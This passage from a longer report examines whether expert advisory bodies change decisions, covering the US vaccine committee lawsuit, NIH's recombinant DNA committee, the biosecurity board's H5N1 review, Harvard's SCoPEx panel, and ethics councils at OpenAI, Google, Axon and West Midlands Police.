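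The medical groups wanted Murphy to forbid the committee to meet. The government said that, if he found a problem, he should suspend only enough members to restore the balance. Murphy thought this would mean choosing the committee himself by deciding whom to remove. He instead suspended all 13 members the groups had challenged, along with the committee's votes and the cut in childhood vaccines, and left the department to appoint a lawful committee.

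The order protected the older vaccine schedule and the principle that a committee's members must know its subject, but none of the 17 people Kennedy had dismissed got their seats back. FACA gave them no claim to reinstatement because its balance rule governs a committee's make-up, not its members' tenure. A health secretary who dismissed 17 vaccine experts for their advice and replaced them with equally qualified people who leaned the other way would be much harder to challenge.

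#### What the order left paralysed

With two members, the committee has no quorum, so it can't add, change or withdraw a recommendation for any vaccine. Woodward and Zorn complained about this on the government's behalf in June. The committee usually votes on flu vaccines in early summer so that the CDC can adopt its recommendations before autumn. It couldn't vote in 2026, and the government warned that an mRNA flu vaccine then under review at the FDA could not be added to the schedule even if the agency licensed it.

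Doctors on the other side of the lawsuit describe a similar standstill. *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (IDSA Reporter, 2026), published by a medical society that is one of the plaintiffs, lists unresolved issues identified by Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director. They include an extra early dose of measles vaccine for babies during the current outbreak, repeat vaccination against the respiratory virus RSV for people over 75, and updated advice for the winter.

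Murphy and Kennedy share responsibility for the paralysis. Murphy suspended nearly the whole committee at once, which made a gap certain. But he left Kennedy free to fill it, and seven months later Kennedy had not. The government says Murphy might block any new members too. That fear is reasonable if the new members resembled the old ones, but less so if the department appointed a panel of vaccine specialists through its usual process.

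Instead, three weeks after the order, the department changed the committee's rules to put nominations under Kennedy's control, according to *CDC clears path for 2nd vaccine advisory panel overhaul* in Becker's Hospital Review. Health secretaries had always made the appointments, but mostly from names that scientific and medical organisations had put forward and officials had vetted. In May the CDC had to withdraw its notice renewing the committee's charter because it had missed a deadline in the government's new FACA regulations. The charter lapsed, and the CDC had to re-establish the committee. A further charter in June narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines and put more weight on other ways of preventing disease. The department is taking nominations until 31 December 2026, so a new panel probably won't meet before 2027.

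#### The appeal

The government appealed only the part of the order that suspended the 13 members, so the older childhood schedule stays in force for now, whoever wins the appeal.

Its main argument is that nobody can sue over an appointment to an advisory committee. A recommendation has no legal effect until the CDC director adopts it, so on this view the committee's membership harms no one, and anybody with a complaint should challenge the director's decision. Woodward and Zorn also warn that Murphy's approach would have judges checking the credentials of advisers throughout the government.

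The warning has some merit, because judges are poorly placed to decide who counts as an expert. But if the appeals court accepts the main argument in full, FACA's balance requirement will become very hard to enforce. An agency could appoint any committee it liked, and critics could not challenge the committee's membership until its advice had become policy. Advisory-only status, which is supposed to keep advisers independent, would also shield the government's choice of advisers from review.

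Three judges heard the appeal in Boston on 6 October, and some seemed troubled by the remedy. Chief Judge David Barron said the order did not explain why the law allowed Murphy to block the appointees, and that it was "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address", as Raymond reported. The lawyer for the medical groups answered that the suspension was protecting public health. The committee had cancelled two meetings since March and was likely to cancel a third, due later that month.

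The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, listed no decision in late October, and IDSA Reporter still described the committee's future as unresolved on 10 November. If the government wins, Kennedy's 13 appointees could return, or he could appoint others. An executive order of June 2026 already directs the CDC and the committee to update the childhood schedule, so they could try many of the same changes again, this time with the committee's vote.

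### Committees without a government

Some dismissed advisers have carried on without an official role. Nutt set up an independent committee on drugs in January 2010 with money from a private donor, and several of the scientists who had resigned from the official council joined him. That November he and two colleagues published a new ranking in The Lancet, with alcohol as the most harmful drug in Britain overall. The ranking received wide coverage, but British drug law did not change.

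In 2018 the US Environmental Protection Agency disbanded a panel of experts on soot and other fine particles in the air. They met anyway the following year, with help from the Union of Concerned Scientists, and advised cutting the legal limit from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to between 8 and 10. The agency kept the limit at 12 in 2020. Under President Biden it brought several of the scientists back as official advisers, and in 2024 it set the limit at 9. The unofficial report helped keep a lower limit under discussion, but the change required a new president and another official review.

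The closures of 2025 have led to more groups like this. The Commerce Department ended the Census Bureau's scientific advisory committee in March 2025, and its members formed an independent version that has published its own recommendations, according to Scientific American. Other scientists have set up rivals to the federal committees on vaccines and autism. One vaccine group, the Vaccine Integrity Project, publishes how it searches for evidence so that anyone can check its conclusions.

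These groups have more working independence than any official committee, because no minister can dismiss their members or choose their questions. But nobody has to send them confidential data, attend their meetings or reply to their reports. They also have no duty to balance their membership, so readers can judge them only by their methods and reputations. Groups with much worse science can operate with the same freedom.

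The Cancer Letter's *Cancer vaccine policy in limbo as CDC keeps canceling advisory meetings* (2026) reports that medical societies have been trying to do the vaccine committee's job for more than a year. When the American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccine schedule in August 2025, Kennedy warned doctors that the federal law limiting their liability for vaccine injuries did not cover recommendations that differed from the CDC's list. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, calls the societies' work a "Band-Aid" and says they lack the resources to replace a working federal committee.

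They also lack its legal effect, since a society's recommendation does not require insurers to cover a vaccine under federal law. Some states have started to fill that gap. In September 2025, California passed a law that lets its health department consider the societies' recommendations when deciding which vaccines insurers must cover.

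## Whether advice gains force when funding or permission depends on it

California could give the medical societies' vaccine advice legal effect by attaching insurance rules to it. A funder can do something similar without legislation by making a committee's advice a condition of its grants. A scientist who ignores the advice may then lose her laboratory's funding.

Making funding depend on a committee's advice gives the committee power over researchers but not over the funder, which can still reject the advice, change the funding conditions or close the committee.

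### Genetic engineering and federal grants

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University publicly asked their colleagues to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. The group feared that an altered bacterium might spread antibiotic resistance or cause cancer. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee on the risks. NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that October, and in June 1976 NIH issued guidelines based on the committee's work.

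The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research sorted experiments by risk, set laboratory precautions for each level and ruled out a few experiments altogether. Some officials in the health department wanted to issue them as formal regulations, but the government never did, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014). Instead, NIH made compliance a condition of its grants. A university that took NIH money for any recombinant DNA research had to follow the guidelines in all such research, whoever paid for it, and had to run a local biosafety committee. If the university broke the rules, NIH could suspend or end its funding.

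In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, with cells carrying recombinant DNA, without the approval he needed at home. NIH took away some of his funding, and he resigned as head of his division. American regulators had little power over treatment in foreign hospitals, but NIH could still penalize Cline through his grants in Los Angeles.

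Grants were only part of the reason universities complied. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a panel of residents studied it, and members of Congress soon introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the field. Universities preferred guidelines that scientists had helped write. In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, added more members from outside science, which made it harder to dismiss the committee as researchers judging themselves.

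The tie to NIH also let opponents go to court, because NIH's approval of an experiment was an official government act, and they could hardly have sued over the committee's opinion alone. In 1983 NIH accepted the committee's advice to approve a University of California field test of bacteria altered to reduce frost damage to crops. The activist Jeremy Rifkin sued, and in 1984 a federal judge blocked the test because NIH had not properly studied the environmental effects.

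### Reviewing gene therapy in public

In the 1980s the committee took on human gene therapy, in which doctors put genetic material into a patient to treat a disease. Researchers sent the committee their protocol, the detailed plan for a trial. Members reviewed it, questioned the researchers at an open meeting and voted. The NIH director then decided whether the trial could go ahead. The first approved treatment began in September 1990, on a four-year-old girl with an inherited immune deficiency.

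The FDA reviewed the same trials, and nobody could lawfully start one without its consent. But it did so in private, largely to protect trade secrets. The committee's meetings were the public's main chance to watch experts argue about a trial before it began.

Harold Varmus, who ran NIH for most of the 1990s, thought one federal review was enough. Brown's *Zooming Through Review* describes NIH "quietly" moving the committee, then made up of 14 scientists and nine public representatives, out of routine protocol review. By the end of 1997, NIH had given up its power to approve protocols. Researchers still had to submit them, and the committee discussed new kinds of trial in public, but researchers no longer needed its approval.

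In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. When the committee considered the trial in 1995, some members worried about infusing an altered virus directly into the livers of volunteers who were not seriously ill, and the researchers agreed to use a vein elsewhere in the body. The FDA later had them switch back to the liver, and nobody told the committee. After the death, NIH discovered that scientists running trials with the same type of virus had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events to it. Its guidelines had required them to report every one, but NIH evidently hadn't been checking.

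The medical journalist Young recounts that NIH responded by strengthening the committee's oversight. Starting in 2000, researchers had to complete its review before enrolling anyone. They could still reject its recommendations, but the FDA and their own universities would know if they did.

The Institute of Medicine's 2014 study, which NIH had requested, advised keeping public review only for exceptional protocols. According to the National Academies, it also concluded that researchers could send the committee the protocol they had written for the FDA, without the extra paperwork. In April 2019, NIH went further and ended protocol review, saying that it duplicated other requirements (NIH, 2019). NIH also closed its national database of gene-transfer studies.

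James Wilson, a prominent gene-therapy researcher who had led the trial in which Gelsinger died, thought the committee could retire after "a job well done" (Medical Xpress, 2018). He knew the committee's work unusually well, but he also stood to gain from lighter review.

The case for ending the review was fairly good. Even companies that have never taken a federal grant need the FDA's consent, and the agency's staff had far more experience of gene therapy in 2019 than in 1990. Local biosafety committees and ethics boards also continued to review each trial. But Gelsinger's trial weakens the claim that the committee was redundant, because its members had publicly raised a relevant danger and the FDA had privately set aside their precaution.

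### What became of the successor

NIH renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC) and broadened its remit, but its advice carried less force. It advised on emerging biotechnologies when NIH asked, and no trial had to wait for its opinion. Its subjects included gene drives, which spread a gene through a wild population, and research uses of personal health data.

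In May 2025 the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, emailed NExTRAC's members that the committee was closing, according to a news report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Public Citizen found that the government's committee database lists saving money as the reason. NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* estimates that the committee cost about $421,000 a year, half of it for staff.

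Official records conflict about the end of NExTRAC. Public Citizen dates the termination to June 2025, but NIH filed a new two-year charter on 24 September. Five days later the committee held its last meeting, which opened with a "Recognition of NExTRAC Accomplishments", according to NIH's *NExTRAC Meeting Agenda* (2025). The new charter may have served only to keep that meeting lawful. NIH's website still describes the committee in the present tense and lists 14 members. The committee's latest report dates from November 2025, and it appears to have done nothing in 2026.

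The guidelines remained in place after the committee ended. In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing them with a policy on all biological hazards, which would give local biosafety committees a stronger role and cut the paperwork for low-risk research. It took comments on the draft until 19 October. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) explains that the agency gathered views through six regional listening sessions, smaller meetings and an online portal. Fifty years earlier, NIH had relied on a standing committee for this work. Once a funder has written advice into its grant terms, it can enforce and even rewrite those terms without the adviser.

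### The bird flu papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had a harder task in 2011, because the research was finished and the money spent. The government had announced the board in 2004 to advise on biological research that could be misused. Under the U.S. Code's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity*, it can offer only "technical advice, guidance, or recommendations". NIH provides its staff.

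That autumn two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, were trying to publish studies in which they had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets to study how flu might spread between people. H5N1 rarely infected people, but more than half of those with confirmed infections had died. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) reported that NIH had funded both studies.

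Eight of the board's members began receiving the manuscripts on 12 October, with instructions to destroy them after review. The rest of the board soon joined the review, which took five and a half weeks, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. In December the board recommended that the journals, *Science* and *Nature*, publish the general findings but omit details that could help someone misuse them. Its members defended this advice in both journals early in 2012, according to Healio's *NSABB defends decision to not publicize details of engineered virulent H5N1 strain* (2012).

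The health department accepted the recommendation and passed it to the authors and journals, but none of them had to follow it. The editors delayed publication and said they would consider cutting the details if the government found a way to share them with scientists and health officials who needed them, but the government never did. Flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in this kind of work in January. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, most of them flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

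The board met again in private on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some changes. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone do harm in the near term and might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. They also worried that holding back the results could damage cooperation with other countries. The six dissenters thought that someone could misuse Fouchier's paper soon and that health officials could not benefit from it quickly. The board also wanted Fouchier to leave out some additional information he had given it, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012).

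Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports that Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, then complained in a letter to NIH that the meeting had favoured publication from the start. He had reason to worry about the setting, because NIH had paid for the research and supplied the board's staff. NIH's *Meeting of the NSABB to Review Manuscripts on H5N1 Transmissibility Research* (2012) confirms this, and that the board's advice went to NIH's director and the health secretary. But the members also had clearer papers and new evidence in March, and a third of them still voted against publishing the more disputed paper, so the meeting was probably more than a formality.

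The government accepted the second recommendation in April, and both papers appeared by the end of June. By a simple count, the government had followed both of the board's recommendations, but the first achieved only a delay because nobody had a workable way to carry it out.

The Dutch government had more power over publication. It told Fouchier that he needed an export licence before sending his revised paper to an American journal. He objected, but he applied for the licence and waited for it, since publishing without one could have led to prosecution.

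### From advice on papers to conditions on grants

The board had long argued that officials should identify risky work early, not when a paper is ready to publish. On 29 March 2012, a day before the second recommendation, the government released a policy for reviewing such research both while federal agencies were deciding whether to fund it and while it was under way. Butler and Ledford noted the timing in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. The new policy probably made publication easier to accept, because it was meant to catch the next case sooner.

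In October 2014 the government went further and paused funding for some "gain-of-function" experiments, which give an organism a new or stronger trait. The pause covered experiments on flu and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, which officials expected to make the viruses more dangerous or better at spreading. The government asked the biosecurity board how to handle such work in future.

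In July 2014, NIH had told 11 of the board's 23 members by email that their service was over. NIH presented this as ordinary turnover, and the members had already served beyond their normal terms. Little evidence suggests that NIH was punishing anyone for a vote. Still, the board had not met since November 2012, and the emails came while accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories were in the news. The new members took on one of the board's hardest questions with much less experience of the earlier dispute. Under the board's present charter, members can stay after their terms expire until a successor arrives, which keeps seats filled but makes those members easy to replace.

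In 2016 the reconstituted board recommended extra federal review for a small group of experiments that might create a virus able to cause a pandemic. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) describes the system that followed in 2017, in which the health department weighs the risks of such experiments before deciding whether to fund them. The board's advice had only delayed two finished papers in 2012, but it could now affect whether a study began.

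But a new government can quickly change funding conditions. In 2023 the board recommended wider oversight, and a 2024 policy adopted much of that advice. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it and to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime.

The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. If a proposal might fall under the ban, a new "independent third-party review body" must examine it before an agency can fund it. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years.

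This sanction is much harsher than any that backed the biosecurity board's advice, and the policy doesn't mention the board. The funding agencies set up the new body, and its members can include government officials, so calling it "independent" seems an overstatement. Its verdict is still formally a recommendation. However, it must name its members and publish a yearly account of its recommendations, which partly addresses GAO's complaint that the health department tells the public too little about how it reviews risky research.

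As of September 2026, NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page listed five voting members out of a possible 25 and no meetings since November 2024. Congress requires the board to exist, but the charter posted on the page dated from April 2024 and had passed its two-year term.

The board's last listed assignment was to study how AI models and other computational tools might help someone design a dangerous pathogen, and what could reduce the risk. The July policy mostly leaves purely computational research alone, but calls for the White House science office to convene officials from several agencies to monitor it.

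Scientists disagree about the new conditions. The American Society for Microbiology said the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research that helps detect and treat disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the vague wording will confuse people about what the government will fund. Vague advice does little harm if scientists can ignore it, but they may drop harmless experiments too if their university could lose its funding for five years over a wrong guess.

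### Harvard's balloon

The advisory committee for Harvard's SCoPEx experiment had no federal authority. Frank Keutsch, David Keith and their colleagues wanted to study solar geoengineering, which means cooling the Earth by putting reflective particles high in the atmosphere. They planned to release up to a couple of kilograms of a substance such as chalk dust from a balloon about 20 kilometres up and measure what happened to it. Private donors, including Bill Gates, supported the wider Harvard programme.

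In 2019 Harvard's dean of engineering and its vice provost for research appointed an outside committee, chaired by Louise Bedsworth, a California state official. No law required them to. The force of the committee's advice depended on Harvard's permission, because the university and the researchers had agreed not to fly until the committee had completed its review.

The first flight, planned for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have tested the balloon and its equipment without releasing any particles. In February the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region, joined Swedish environmental groups in demanding that the organisers cancel it. They opposed the technology itself and complained that nobody had consulted them. On 31 March the committee recommended suspending the flight until the team had held discussions with the public in Sweden. The researchers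 complied. At about the same time the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation, which was going to launch the balloon, decided not to take part.

The experiment never flew. In March 2024 Harvard announced that Keutsch was no longer pursuing it. He said he wanted to work on other things, and Keith had already left for the University of Chicago. Three years of delay and opposition must have made the project less attractive, but neither Harvard nor the committee had ordered the researchers to abandon it.

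Public opposition probably mattered most here. Once the launch company had pulled out, the balloon could not have flown from Kiruna whatever the committee advised. The committee contributed by treating consent as part of its job. The test would have released nothing and posed very little physical danger, so a panel that looked only at safety would probably have approved it. The committee also delayed a project of the university that had appointed it, which is evidence against the view that such committees exist only for show.

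Public alarm helped to get the recombinant DNA rules written, and grant conditions kept them in force long after most people had stopped worrying. The committee supplied the technical content, and its open meetings helped build trust in the rules. The biosecurity board had the least influence over the two papers, when it could only argue its case, and rather more once agencies applied its ideas to new grants. Both committees could shape the requirements for researchers, but they needed someone else to enforce them.

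### Research that needs no grant

A condition on funding affects only people who want the money. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico to try to reflect sunlight. It had no advisory committee and did not ask the Mexican government for permission. Harvard's researchers had meanwhile held back a balloon flight that would have released nothing. Funding conditions may therefore restrain only the most careful researchers. Mexico responded to the Make Sunsets release in January 2023 by announcing a ban on such experiments.

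Supporters of funding conditions can answer that the conditions often cover research the grants don't fund, as NIH's did for recombinant DNA. The July 2026 policy similarly requires institutions with federal life-science funding to report dangerous research that other sponsors pay for. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, but under the policy, failing to do so may count against them if they ever apply for federal funding.

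Private companies have also followed public guidelines voluntarily. In the early 1980s, drug companies submitted plans for large-scale production with recombinant DNA to NIH's committee, although they didn't need NIH grants. They wanted public confidence, and Congress might have regulated them if they had refused. Companies have less reason to comply when legislation looks unlikely.

The most reliable way to extend funding conditions to everyone is to make them law. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, made NIH's guidelines compulsory for everyone working with recombinant DNA in the city, including companies. The FDA's control over gene-therapy trials similarly covers companies nationwide.

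No similar American law covers all private research on pathogens, though federal law controls who may hold certain especially dangerous agents. GAO has asked for a single body to assess the overall risk from high-containment laboratories, including privately funded work on viruses that could cause a pandemic, but by December 2025 the government had not created one. The July 2026 policy acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research will take further legislation, and leaves private funding to a working group of officials. Two bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would set up an independent board with the power to approve or refuse high-risk research, but only if it is federally funded.

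## Whether boards set up by companies and police forces change decisions

No law requires AI companies or British police forces to have an ethics board, just as none required Harvard to appoint a committee for its balloon experiment. Those that set one up usually want advice on a product they hope to sell or a tool they hope to use. Apart from a few bodies such as Meta's Oversight Board, these boards can only advise, and the organisation that set them up can close them at any time.

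### OpenAI's council and the erotica plan

OpenAI announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. The council had eight members, from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. They were to advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). The company promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings. It did not promise to publish or respond to the advice, and it added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

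OpenAI had already consulted some of the members informally about parental controls. They advised on which controls to build first and how to word the message telling parents that a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI had good reason to take this advice because it had already decided to build the controls.

*OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included* reported that the council had no suicide prevention expert. The omission was awkward because the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, was suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him.

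Hours after the council's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that ChatGPT would soon offer erotica to verified adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Altman hadn't warned his staff. The council had first met the week before, but OpenAI's account of that session doesn't mention the plan.

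In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on the feature, and every member reportedly objected. They argued that erotic chats could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would get around the age limit. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told them it would go ahead despite their concerns. The Decoder describes a unanimous vote, but Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* mentions only a unanimous warning, so the members may not have voted formally.

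In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published on 27 February, OpenAI said it was working closely with experts from the council. That was probably true of the safety features it described, but the public did not know that the same experts opposed another of the company's plans, and the update did not mention it.

The Journal revealed the dispute in March. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely.

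### What stopped the feature

The timing suggests that the council's objection does not fully explain OpenAI's decision. The feature had already missed its original December launch date when OpenAI heard the objection in January, and the company kept working on it. In early March, before the Journal's report, OpenAI postponed the launch again, saying that other products came first and that the feature was still coming.

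Technical failures explain much of the delay, and would have held up the launch even if the council had never existed. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it hard to reverse this safely. When they used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company's software for estimating users' ages at one point mistook about 12 per cent of minors for adults. About 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so some 12 million could have been misclassified. The Next Web gives an error rate of roughly 10 per cent, apparently for users of all ages. OpenAI told the Journal that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

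Some investors had a different objection, asking why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside". The Next Web suggests this may have been decisive, and heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* attributes the decision to both investors and internal resistance. Both rely on the same Financial Times article, so they count as one piece of evidence. But OpenAI also closed its video app, Sora, and scaled back shopping inside ChatGPT that week, which fits the explanation. In Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), Gus Hurwitz of the University of Pennsylvania said he saw "simply a pure business decision" by a company that didn't want to frighten potential investors.

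Employees had raised some of the same dangers as the council, including compulsive use, and some questioned whether the project fitted OpenAI's mission. Their doubts probably influenced the company more day to day than the advice of a council that met occasionally, because OpenAI needed employees to build the feature.

Publicity is the hardest of these pressures to assess. The Journal's report can't have caused the delay in early March, but it came before OpenAI went from promising the feature to shelving it. The report also made the advice harder to overrule, because the public now knew that the company's own experts had warned of a particular kind of death. OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths, and a lawyer in the next one could have quoted the warning. That must have made going ahead look riskier, although nobody has shown that it was decisive.

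The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI now wants to wait for long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, which is close to the council's main worry. The council's members may have persuaded somebody, but a wish for more research is also less embarrassing to admit than broken filters or nervous investors, so the stated reason is weak evidence that they did. The council probably contributed to the decision, mainly after somebody leaked its advice.

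The feature still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper. The council continued, but by June OpenAI's launch announcement listed six members, down from eight, with Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford missing. OpenAI does not appear to have explained why, and nothing connects their absence to the dispute.

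OpenAI has kept citing the council when it launches safety features, such as an optional alert to a friend or relative when an adult user may be in danger of self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) credits the council, among others, with informing the alert's design and quotes one member, Munmun De Choudhury, in support. Another member, Mathilde Cerioli, spoke in October at an OpenAI event on teenagers and AI, which Langreo (2026) covered in *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures*. The members may well have improved these products, but the public hears from them mostly when they agree with the company.

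### Google's nine-day council

Google closed its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council before the members could advise on anything. Walker (2019) announced the council on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. Its eight members were to meet four times that year to consider hard cases under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions.

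The members of Google's AI ethics council included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who was then also on the European Commission's expert group, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. James's views on gay and transgender people, immigration and the environment angered many Google employees. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti withdrew within days. By 1 April, almost a thousand people, including Google staff and outside academics, had signed a protest letter, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* (Johnson and Lichfield, 2019) puts the final number of employees who signed at nearly 2,500.

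The petitioners had asked Google to remove James. On 4 April the company closed the whole council instead, saying that in the current environment the council "can't function as we wanted". Removing James would have angered conservatives in Washington, and keeping her would have meant a fight with Google's own staff. Closing the council avoided both, and Google had not come to depend on it.

The protesters had a reasonable case, because James had no particular expertise in AI and people whom facial recognition might harm could fairly doubt that she would protect them. Google's defenders could reply that she represented the views of many Americans, and that a council on contested values shouldn't consist only of people Google's employees like. In the terms Cash and colleagues use, Google tried to make the council legitimate to conservatives and lost the support of the people who would have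 had to carry out the council's advice.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, one of the members, regretted the closure. In *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) explains that the council was going to spend an entire day at its first meeting looking for weaknesses in a draft policy on facial recognition. That was at least a quarter of the time Google expected from the members all year. The council would have been testing a policy Google had already written rather than choosing one, but it would apparently have seen the draft while Google could still change it. By contrast, OpenAI's council got a briefing on a product three months after the company's chief executive had announced it.

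### Axon's Taser drone

Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, gave its advisers more freedom. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board with outside experts in law, computing, policing and civil liberties, who reviewed products that Axon was still considering and could publish reports. In June 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify putting it on body cameras. Axon publicly agreed not to sell it for the time being. The company gave up little by agreeing, because it had no such product on the market and had its own doubts about accuracy.

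The harder test was a proposal to let a few police forces try a drone that carried a Taser. The board spent more than a year on it, and in May 2022 members voted eight to four against the trial. Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings, which schools could install along with networks of cameras.

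This plan was much bigger than the one the board had rejected, and the board had not reviewed it. Members had urged Axon to hold back when they learned of the plan, and they now objected in public. On 5 June Axon paused the project. The next day nine members, most of the board, announced that they were resigning, saying they had lost faith in Axon as a responsible partner.

Smith replied that it was unfortunate the members had left before the company could address their technical questions, and he described the drone as an idea still far from being a product. His point about Uvalde had merit. Police there had waited in the school for more than an hour before confronting the gunman, and a machine that could disable an attacker without risking an officer's life is worth considering. The members objected mainly that Axon had announced the drone while they were still examining a narrower version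 of the idea.

The pause came a day before the resignations became public, so the resignations can't have been its only cause. Smith was already facing wide criticism, including from his own ethics board, and he may have known that members were about to leave. The board's earlier vote made that criticism more damaging because reporters could write that the company had overruled its experts within weeks.

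The resignations also left Axon without most of the advisers who had obtained its promise on face recognition, though it created a new advisory council. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Axon called this early field research, and face recognition had improved considerably since 2019. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had served on the old board, criticised the company for moving ahead without enough public debate.

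### The West Midlands committee

West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham, has one of the few police ethics committees that routinely publish their advice. The force and its police and crime commissioner, the elected official who oversees it, set up the committee in 2019. Its members review the force's data projects and can advise the force to continue, change or stop them, but the chief constable decides. The committee's published papers and minutes include complaints from members that they don't have enough information.

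In 2020, West Midlands Police was leading a Home Office-funded project to predict who would commit a first serious offence with a gun or knife. The developers had reported accuracy of up to 75 per cent, but they then found a coding error, and the corrected figure was below 20 per cent. The committee advised unanimously against continuing with the tool in that form, and work on it stopped. Journalists learned about the error because the committee published its papers.

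This is good evidence of openness but weaker evidence that the committee can stop something its force wants. The developers had found the error themselves, and few police chiefs would fight for a tool that was usually wrong.

In *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (2024), Marion Oswald, a law professor who had chaired the committee, and her colleagues studied the committee's wider influence and how the force handled its recommendations. They found that its reviews had helped shape how the force's data scientists developed new tools, but that its influence depended on committed leaders and adequate resources, and that officers who would use the tools took too little part. That last weakness matters because an officer may still treat a risk score as a fact, even if the data scientist who built the tool met every condition the committee set. Oswald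 knew the committee better than any outsider could, but she also had an interest in finding that it was worthwhile.

Newer technology may be a bigger problem for the committee than reluctant police chiefs. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), Relins and Birks argue that existing safeguards for police AI assume narrow systems, which do one task. To build such a system, somebody has to define the task, collect examples and measure errors, and this work produces the numbers a reviewer needs. It is also slow and expensive, so reviewers can keep up with new tools.

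General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, remove both advantages. The same model can draft an email, summarise a witness statement or sort reports about vulnerable children, and each new use takes only as long as writing a prompt. Nobody has to define a correct answer first. Developers could measure the violence predictor's 75 per cent figure, and later correct it, because the person either committed an offence or didn't. A summary can mislead even if every sentence is true, because it can leave out an important fact. The usual remedies, expert evaluation and human checks, also work less well because fluent text makes a weak conclusion look well reasoned.

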